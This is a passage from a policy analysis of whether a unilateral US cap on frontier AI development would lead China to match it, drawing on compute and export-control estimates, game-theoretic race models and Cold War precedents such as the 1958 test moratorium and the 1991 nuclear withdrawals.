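Anthropic estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing gaps in the export controls. That lead would give American labs more time to spend on safety. But Chinese labs that could no longer copy American models would already be relying on their own research, so an American cap would have little further effect on their speed.

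### If China pools its chips

Parrack considers three ways the compute advantage might fail to protect the United States. China might pool its compute when the United States could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

CSIS argues that China only needs to pool enough chips for one lab to match the best American lab, so national totals are not the right measure. It thinks China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

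Parrack's figures imply that pooling compute could make a large difference. Even without a US cap, a project that used all of China's AI compute would have more than the leading American lab, unless the leading Chinese lab already has at least 29 per cent of China's total. American labs together would still have nine times as much as the Chinese project, so the danger arises only if they cannot or will not combine.

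In practice, China could not put all its chips into one project, because its companies and armed forces need some of them. Many of its chips are also much weaker than American ones. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. At five to one, China would need 2.5 million Huawei chips to match 500,000 of the best American ones, but CSIS's projection includes only 1.9 million Chinese-made chips. Chips in a training cluster must also exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, although Chinese hardware is catching up.

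CSIS expects pooling to stop working once a single frontier model needs millions of chips, which it thinks could happen by 2030. Pooling is therefore a greater threat to a cap adopted soon than to one adopted several years from now, unless Chinese chip production grows quickly.

### If export controls fail

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already ended up in China despite the controls. If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including cooling, that is 750,000 to 1.5 million chips, none of which are in CSIS's total.

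Chinese companies have also used restricted chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asian data centres. At the time, American law restricted sales of the chips but not remote access to them. Rhodium Group reports that a new Commerce Department rule has since closed this loophole. It also requires licences for five more countries where the risk of companies diverting chips to China is high.

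China's own chipmakers are unlikely to make up for lost imports quickly. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period of an intelligence explosion would be 2027 and 2028, when the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be trying to catch up. China would probably still rely partly on smuggled chips and wafers, so weak enforcement in those two years could hurt a capped United States more than the slow growth of Chinese production.

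### If the United States loses its lead by accident

The United States could lift a cap if its lead came under threat, but the government would have to notice the threat in time. CSIS warns that Washington might not discover major Chinese technological advances until one to two years after they happen. That could be longer than the year China would need to catch up if American labs stood still.

CSIS was mainly concerned with hidden data centres and new ways of making chips. A new AI model is harder to hide once a company sells access to it. But Anthropic observes that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones proprietary, which makes those models harder for outsiders to study.

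Even if China took the lead, it might not keep it. With equally good AI, the leading American lab would do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival. The United States would regain the lead after lifting the cap unless China's better AI had by then made Chinese research more than 1.9 times as productive. American labs could also learn from any Chinese models they could access.

A simple calculation shows when the United States might no longer be able to regain the lead. Suppose research speeds up tenfold at a constant percentage rate over Gan's 18-month takeoff, neither side gets more chips and neither can copy the other. China would then begin to pull away only once it was ahead by 28 per cent of the whole takeoff. Getting that far ahead would take China about 18 months if the United States stopped at the start of the takeoff with the two sides level, but less than six months if the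 United States stopped halfway through.

These numbers depend on Gan's assumption that AI will greatly accelerate research. If the total gain were less than 1.9-fold, the side with more chips could always catch up. If China pooled enough chips to equal the leading American lab, any lead it gained could be permanent. Rhodium Group sees the fundamental question in the debate over technology controls as whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or only have gradual effects. Brose's warning therefore matters most late in the takeoff, when a government would have the least time to notice a mistake and lift the cap.

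### What the lead is worth

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but questions whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims. The danger would depend on which capabilities China led in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too.

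Even a few months' lead could give a government a serious advantage. With a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it could find software flaws first and use them before anyone fixes them. But each flaw is useful only until the victim repairs it, so this example does not show that a short lead would bring lasting dominance. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest in which adoption, exports and political stability also matter.

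Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh everything else, the United States might not be able to control it either. In the lottery model, a cap is worthwhile only if the national prize is not too large compared with the harm from racing. A government that expects AI powerful enough to make the prize enormous also has reason to expect greater harm from losing control of it, so the prospect of extremely powerful AI does not by itself count against a cap.

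## Why might another state answer a cap with restraint of its own?

The calculations so far let foreign firms react to a cap but gave their government no reason to adopt one. If it did, the home country would give up much less by going first. Four things might lead a foreign government to adopt matching restraint, and each has its own requirements:

- It fears the same catastrophe. It must then think that racing is dangerous enough to outweigh the prize, and that its own restraint would reduce the danger.
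- It was racing mainly out of fear of the first state. The cap must then make the first state less threatening, and the other government must be able to see this.
- The cap reveals what the first state believes about the danger. This works only if the first state knows something the other does not, and if a less worried state would not have adopted the cap.
- The cap is the first move in a repeated exchange. Each side must then see what the other is doing and be able to respond before the race is over.

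Matching may help mainly by allowing a longer pause. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower six months behind, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses and to 27 per cent if both do. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, but a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger for both. If the follower's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance after a 24-month joint pause is still 79 per cent.

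### When fear of catastrophe is enough

Critics of a pause often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by competing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. A state in that position would never match another state's cap.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if catastrophe is unlikely. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither does, both get 0. If both do, each has an even chance of winning. The winner may lose control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

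| What the two states do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This state races, the other pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| This state pauses, the other races | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a state does better to race whatever the other state does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, a state whose rival pauses does better to pause as well, because it would lose 1.00 by racing alone. The game changes at 10 per cent, or in general at *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from a catastrophe. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the game would change at 1 per cent.

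*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reached a similar conclusion despite its title. In its model, each country develops AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*. Accelerating while the rival keeps to the baseline therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If this gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, the game is a coordination game, in which joint restraint and joint racing are both stable.

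So the dispute is mostly about how large the danger is compared with the prize. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the more basic objection that companies can behave as if they were racing even if going fast is not clearly good for them.

Both models also imply, less helpfully for advocates of a cap, that a state should race if it expects its rival to race, even when the danger is high. In the table, such a state gets −1.80 by racing and −2.60 by pausing.

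However, both models have the states choose at the same time, whereas a foreign government could see a cap before deciding how to respond. If both states put the danger at 20 per cent, the second state does best by matching the first's pause, so the first can safely pause. The risk is that the second state puts the danger at only 5 per cent and races.

Suppose the first state sees a 20 per cent danger and could not lift its pause later. If it races, the other state races too, and the first state gets −1.80. If it pauses, it gets 0 if the other state matches and −2.60 if not. Pausing is better if the chance of a match is above about 31 per cent. If losing to the other state were three times as bad, that threshold would rise to 38 per cent. Fear of losing therefore means that the first state needs more confidence in the other, but it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

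### If the states do not start level

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest, in a model where one state can be ahead. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe brings a loss of *C*, which can exceed 1. A state that races has a better chance of winning against one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that pauses faces no such risk and can still win, so the "pause" resembles a strict cap more than a complete stop. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

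Their formulas give two thresholds when the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each state would match a pause if the harm from a catastrophe were more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. It would pause even if its rival kept racing only if the harm were more than about 8.9 times that value. Between the two thresholds, both states may pause or both may race, depending on whether they trust each other.

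A winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 would lower the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because a state that races is then less sure of winning.

Suppose instead that the leader would win 85 per cent of the time if both states did the same thing. It would then pause on its own once the harm from catastrophe exceeded about 2.0, but the follower would match the pause only above 3.4. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 15 to 44 per cent. A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing to match, which is a problem for the United States if it acts first.

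Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of losing control of AI is rising. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they accept that the major powers still seem to expect more benefit than harm from racing. Their evidence of rising concern is mostly open letters, American opinion polls, President Biden's executive order, the British safety summit and new safety institutes. Little of it shows what Chinese leaders think. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" over AI, but its author is unsure what to make of the speech.

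### If the other state is racing out of fear

A state may care more about not losing than about winning. This can lead to what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself frightens another into responding, and both end up less safe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about what the United States or China might do if it thought the other was close to superintelligence, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

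A state that races only because it fears losing would match a cap much more readily than one that wants to dominate. Suppose that winning is worth nothing to it, losing still costs it 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If its rival pauses, racing gives it −0.45 and pausing gives it 0, so it would rather pause too. It would still race against a rival that races, because racing then gives it about −0.93 and pausing about −1.40, and from the outside it would look like a state that wanted to dominate.

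A cap would reassure a rival that would rather not race only if it made the home country less threatening. If the United States limited research, it would still have far more chips than China and could lift the limit at any time. If it also tightened export controls, China might reasonably see the two policies together as a plan to stay ahead safely. Tighter controls would also protect the American lead, so a government may have to choose between protecting itself against a rival that races and reassuring one that would rather not.

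China may also be less focused than the United States on building frontier models and more focused on spreading them through its economy, according to evidence cited by Abraham and colleagues. If so, Beijing might find a limit on frontier research fairly easy to accept, but its acceptance would also remove less danger.

### What a cap might reveal

American labs usually develop the most capable models first, so their government may learn about a danger before others do. It could publish a warning, but a rival may suspect a trick because issuing a warning requires little sacrifice. A cap is more convincing because the United States would lose ground if nobody followed.

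Under the payoffs in the table, a state that sees a 20 per cent danger should pause if the chance that the other state will match it is above 31 per cent. A state that sees a 5 per cent danger needs a chance above 68 per cent, because pausing alone would leave it about three times as badly off as a joint race. Between these thresholds, only the more worried state would adopt a cap, so the other state could infer from a cap how much danger its rival saw. If that raised its own estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent, it would match the cap.

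If the other state were almost certain to match a cap, even a state that saw little danger would adopt one, since both states do better when neither races. The other state could then learn nothing about the danger from the cap. A conditional cap that can be withdrawn with little loss is less informative for the same reason, though it is safer for the country that adopts it.

Brandt's model of pollution relies on a similar effect, in which a cut at home shows other countries that cutting is cheap. Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Roussel and colleagues include this effect, because both assume that the states already agree about the danger.

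A foreign government might also draw the wrong conclusion from an American cap. It could attribute the cap to public anger about jobs or electricity bills, or decide that American labs were careless and its own were not.

### A cap as the first move in an exchange

Even a state in a prisoner's dilemma may match another state's cap if it expects that state to lift the cap otherwise. Abraham and colleagues study this in a version of their game with many rounds. The game ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Both countries begin at the baseline pace, but if either accelerates, both do so from then on. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

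Suppose that accelerating against a cautious rival is worth an extra 2 and the shared danger does 1 worth of harm. In a single round, both countries would accelerate. In the repeated game, a country that cheats gets the extra 2 only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, and the returns from AI in the meantime are the same at either pace, cheating is worth only 0.2 and restraint is stable. If the chance is above 50 per cent, restraint breaks down. A "round" is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond, so this reason for matching a rival's restraint is weakest near the end of the race.

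Repeated interaction does not always encourage restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium of the single-round game, and repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make competition worse. Cooperation may become possible when the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

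### Fudenberg and Koh's race against safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, combine shared danger with the ability to respond at any moment. Their model has four parts:

1. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.
2. Safety advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than racing. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as safety.
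3. Disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety. The risk grows, or at least does not fall, as the distance increases.
4. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate α from its own progress at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β from its rival's.

For example, suppose racing for a year adds 20 percentage points to a firm's profit growth and takes 10 points off its rival's. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the risk of disaster is the same however far AI development is ahead of safety.

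If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up 10 points of growth from its own progress but avoids losing 5 points to its rival. The net cost is 5 points a year, or (1 − *g*)(α − β), so joint pacing is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of more than 5 per cent a year. If the rival races whatever happens, a firm that slows down gives up the full 10 points, or (1 − *g*)α. It would do so only to avoid a risk of more than 10 per cent a year. This gives three ranges:

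- Below 5 per cent, only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose the risk is 7 per cent and firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year. Joint pacing is then worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, and joint racing about 8.3 times. If one firm promised to pace whatever happened, its rival could get 14.3 by racing. If the first firm instead threatened to race as soon as its rival did, the rival would get 10 by pacing and about 8.3 by racing, so it would pace. A cap in this range would therefore need to be conditional to attract matching restraint. Above a 10 per cent risk, an unconditional cap would also work, because the danger alone would deter the other firm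 from racing.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits. Both pace only after that. China might therefore be willing to match an American cap, but only after it had caught up with the United States.

The leader also cannot protect itself for long against a rival that never stops racing. In an example Fudenberg and Koh give from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down until a racing rival catches up, then races again, and ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. Once the rival has caught up, slowing down no longer reduces the danger, because the rival's own models are now ahead of safety.

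With a 7 per cent risk, two evenly matched firms that had run ahead of safety research would stop and wait only if it needed less than about 20 months to catch up, and would otherwise keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If it moved at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent, and a 7 per cent risk would rule out the racing equilibrium. A country with a cap might make others more likely to match its restraint by publishing its safety research.

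Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, but suggest in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to go slower than such a firm would. But both players in the model have the same top speed and agree about the danger, neither of which is certain for the two countries.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

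So far, each firm can see the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays secret for a fixed time before the firm deploys it and it begins to earn profits and create risk. A firm that breaks an understanding can race in secret for that whole period, and it keeps the resulting lead even if its rival then races too.

In the example, firms facing a 7 per cent risk can sustain pacing if the delay is less than about 4.7 years. At a risk of 5.5 per cent, the limit is about one year. If profits and risks changed ten times as fast, as they might during a takeoff, the limits would be a tenth as long. Delay matters only when the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent. Below that range firms will not pace even with full transparency, and above it they can sustain pacing however long the delay.

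Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to evaluators such as METR who work inside the company. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement, and CSIS warns that Washington might miss a major Chinese advance for one to two years. This possible lag in detection is therefore a serious obstacle to matching restraint, unless the danger is great enough to deter both countries anyway.

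Detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating, however. In Gan's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But compute keeps growing during a pause, so a lagging country that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start but under six months after two years. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months.

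In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When stopping is permanent and firms cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

### Why the other state might speed up instead

A state that sees little danger has a reason to take advantage of a rival's cap. In the table, a state that sees a 5 per cent danger gets 0.50 by racing against a rival that pauses, but 0 by pausing too. A state that is behind has a further reason to race if the leader's pause gives it its first realistic chance of winning.

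Secrecy makes racing more tempting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked. But if superintelligence gives the winner control as soon as it is switched on, rivals have no chance to retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence would fail unless the chance of catastrophe were well above 50 per cent. The essay replies that this threshold applies only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. That answers the point about the threshold, but a state that fears a secret project still has reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also quotes, thinks this fear would make any arms control agreement extremely unstable.

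Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a grave danger might not restrain a state once the race has begun. Suppose the first state to deploy AGI spends 10 and has an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, with a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the follower expects −200. The expected loss of 200 from the catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Each would therefore rather lead, however terrible the catastrophe, though both would be better off if nobody deployed.

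Tan contrasts this with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries can still choose whether to start racing. In Tan's model, each state assumes that the other will deploy if it does not. A cap is meant to change that assumption. If the follower believed that the leader had really stopped, it would compare −130 for deploying with 0 for waiting, and wait, but if it expected the leader to start again soon, it would hurry to deploy first.

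A state that considers its own AI safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If the follower puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and the leader's at 70, its expected loss from letting the leader deploy is 300 instead of 200. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Two governments could therefore fear the same disaster and still race, because each believes the other's labs create most of the danger.

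In Tan's model, the leader could also make restraint more attractive by sharing the prize. With equally safe AI, if the state that came second kept 45 per cent of the prize, it would expect to gain 36, while the state that deployed first would expect 44 minus its costs of 10, or 34. Neither would then have a reason to deploy first. A cap might therefore be more likely to bring restraint in return if the leading country also credibly promised to share its later gains from AI.

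## Have states matched unilateral restraint in practice?

States have sometimes matched a rival's restraint, mostly when they gave up little by doing so. In four Cold War cases, one superpower gave up a weapon or stopped testing before the other agreed to do the same. The other followed after seven months in 1958 and within eight days in 1991. The United States did not follow the Soviet test halt of 1985. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then secretly broke it. China had no American compute cap to match in 2026, so its statements that year show only how it responds to proposals.

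### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet Union was the first to announce, at the end of March 1958, that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, this put the United States under great political pressure. But the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so an immediate halt would have hurt the American program more. The United States went ahead with its tests in the Pacific.

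That summer, experts from both sides agreed in Geneva that a network of about 180 monitoring stations could detect most explosions above five kilotons. As Time's *A Test-Ban Primer* recounts, President Eisenhower announced on 22 August that American tests would stop on 31 October, and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a ban. The United States had finished its Pacific series four days before the announcement, and it carried out another series in Nevada before the October deadline.

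Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* describes the American and British halt as a one-year commitment whose conditions included no detectable Soviet explosions. The Soviet Union had already resumed testing at the end of September, complaining that nobody had joined its earlier halt, and it set off two more explosions in the first days of November. Eisenhower could have called off the American halt but continued it. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and none of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

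Each side could detect large explosions from a distance, but not small underground ones, which on-site inspections would have helped to detect. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle in June 1957 but would not say how many it would allow. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes part of its reluctance to the risk that inspectors would discover it had far fewer deliverable weapons than it claimed. A state that is behind may therefore resist inspection to hide how far behind it is, even if it means to comply.

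The US halt on nuclear testing covered explosions but not other weapons research. Eisenhower extended the one-year commitment by two months, to the end of 1959. Shortly before it expired, he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. He added that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). Scientists at Los Alamos also ran dozens of experiments that produced tiny nuclear yields, which the government did not count as tests.

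When President Kennedy took office in 1961, the question of whether to resume nuclear tests dominated arms control discussions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. While Kennedy was still considering it, the Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and set off its first explosion on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have started preparing while the moratorium was in force.

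The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing. That delay was probably the main disadvantage of the moratorium for the Americans. American monitoring detected the first Soviet test at once, but it had given no warning that a large series was coming. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

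A narrower offer succeeded in 1963. In June Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect without inspections.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country that already had nuclear ones. They also had reason to discourage other countries from developing biological weapons, which were cheap enough to let a small country kill very large numbers of people.

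The Soviet Union publicly matched Nixon's restraint while greatly expanding its own biological weapons programme. In 1971 it dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, and in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which more than 180 countries have since joined. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet expansion began in the early 1970s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

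Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme but had no proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme in detail. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, about 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

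The Soviet programme was older than Nixon's decision, so the American renunciation did not create it. The renunciation also did not reassure the people who worked in the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had only hidden their work better. The United States had closed facilities and dismissed researchers, but outsiders could not rule out that others remained secret.

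The United States lost little directly, because it had given up weapons it hardly wanted and its nuclear arsenal still deterred an attack. It would have lost much more if biological weapons had decided the balance of power, since it would have kept its promise while falling behind for two decades without knowing it.

This case resembles a compute cap in one worrying way, because much of the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, just as an AI company can use the same chips to serve customers or do capability research.

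### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. The United States did not, but he extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The Reagan administration gave several reasons for refusing to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had recently completed an intensive series of tests. The United States was still developing new warheads, and the administration believed it needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also doubted that it could detect every violation. Instead of joining, it invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the size of an American nuclear explosion.

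Verification became a weaker objection during the moratorium. In July 1986, the Soviet Union allowed American seismologists working with a private environmental group to install instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The next month, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, though it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, and better monitoring and political pressure did not persuade it to stop.

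The Soviet Union gave up more than a year and a half of nuclear testing without getting the United States to do the same. It made up for some of the missed tests by carrying out more than 20 in 1987 after it resumed testing. The two countries began formal talks on testing that November, and in 1988 each measured an explosion at the other's test site, but neither had agreed to stop testing.

Gorbachev tried again in October 1991, announcing a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Congress imposed an American moratorium within a year, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September 1992. The offer had hardly changed since 1985, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by the time Congress acted, which removed much of the reason for developing new warheads.

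### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

President Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush called on the Soviet Union to do the same, but gave the orders without waiting for an answer.

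Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take similar weapons off Soviet ships. He also took more than 500 long-range missiles off alert. Yeltsin confirmed and extended the promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

Neither side had much use for the weapons it gave up. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had dissolved in July 1991, so American nuclear artillery shells in Germany were no longer needed to stop its armies. Both governments also feared that Moscow would lose control of its smaller nuclear weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Soviet republics with thousands of these weapons on their territory were breaking away. Matching Bush's withdrawal gave Moscow a reason to bring the weapons back under central control.

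Compliance was only partly verifiable, because the pledges included no inspections and stored warheads are much harder to count than missile silos. Most of the withdrawals clearly happened, and by mid-1992 Russia had collected the short-range weapons from the other republics. But American officials have since doubted that Russia destroyed everything it promised to, and Russia still has many more such weapons than the United States. The American withdrawal was harder to reverse than a test moratorium because the government destroyed the artillery shells.

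### What separates the matched cases from the others

| First move | Could the other side check? | Response | Cost to the state that moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Yes, except for small underground tests | US and British halt after seven months | Six months without tests, just after finishing a series |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | No, because secret work was easy to hide | Soviet signature in 1972, then about 20 years of secret violation | Small, because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack |
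| Soviet test halt, August 1985 | Yes, increasingly well | None before the halt ended | Almost 19 months without tests |
| US nuclear withdrawals, September 1991 | Only partly | Similar Soviet pledges after eight days | Small, because the weapons had lost most of their purpose |

What a state would lose by following explains its response better than how visible the other side's restraint was. In 1958 the United States agreed to stop nuclear testing only after completing its tests. In 1985 it did not match the Soviet testing halt, which was easy to see, because it still had warheads to develop. The American withdrawals of nuclear weapons in 1991 were hard to check, but the Soviet Union responded in just over a week because both sides wanted to be rid of the weapons. The Soviet Union saw too much promise in new methods of genetic engineering to give up biological weapons.

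Visibility mattered more for what happened afterwards. The United States knew in 1961 that the moratorium had ended and could respond, but it had no such moment with biological weapons. In the previous section's models, restraint between states that would otherwise race depends on their ability to detect violations. The historical cases fit that idea, though detecting a violation helps less if the other side has already prepared to exploit it.

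Timing also affected how credible a first move seemed. In 1958 and 1985, the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing soon after finishing a series of tests, which allowed American officials to dismiss the halt as convenient. A US cap that took effect just after American labs had trained a new generation of models would invite the same suspicion in Beijing.

The Soviet halts worked partly by creating American public pressure on Eisenhower and later on Congress. The United States could not rely on a cap to create the same pressure in China, where the public has far less influence on security policy. A cap might still affect a government that wants to lead on AI rules abroad.

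Four cases support only a weak conclusion. If they were independent, and any rate of matching between 0 and 100 per cent had seemed equally likely beforehand, two matches in four would leave a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between 19 and 81 per cent. In the earlier example, a state that saw a 20 per cent danger would pause first only if the chance of a match was at least 31 per cent. The four cases are consistent with a chance well below or well above that threshold.

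Even that calculation is too generous. All four cases involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union was collapsing during the quickest match. The count is also debatable, because the first Soviet halt ended before anyone had matched it, and the biological case would have looked like a success in 1972 if judged only by signatures. Historians also remember dramatic offers better than modest ones that a rival ignored.

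The speed of the response may apply even less well to AI. Seven months was quick for a nuclear agreement, but it is more than a third of the 18 months Gan assumes for an uncontrolled AI takeoff.

### How China answered the American calls to slow down

The July open letter from employees of AI companies asked the US government to act and made no direct request of China. Chinese officials do not appear to have replied, and no leading Chinese developer appears to have promised to slow its own research. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, also in July.

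Beijing responded to an essay published on 12 September in which Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called for a global AI slowdown. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Amodei considered cooperation with China necessary for such a slowdown. But the essay also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

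The official replies concentrated on the restrictions. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In these remarks, neither ministry said whether China would slow down if the United States did.

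Stan also observes that the commerce ministry treated an executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. The White House disagreed with the essay. The day after it appeared, President Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

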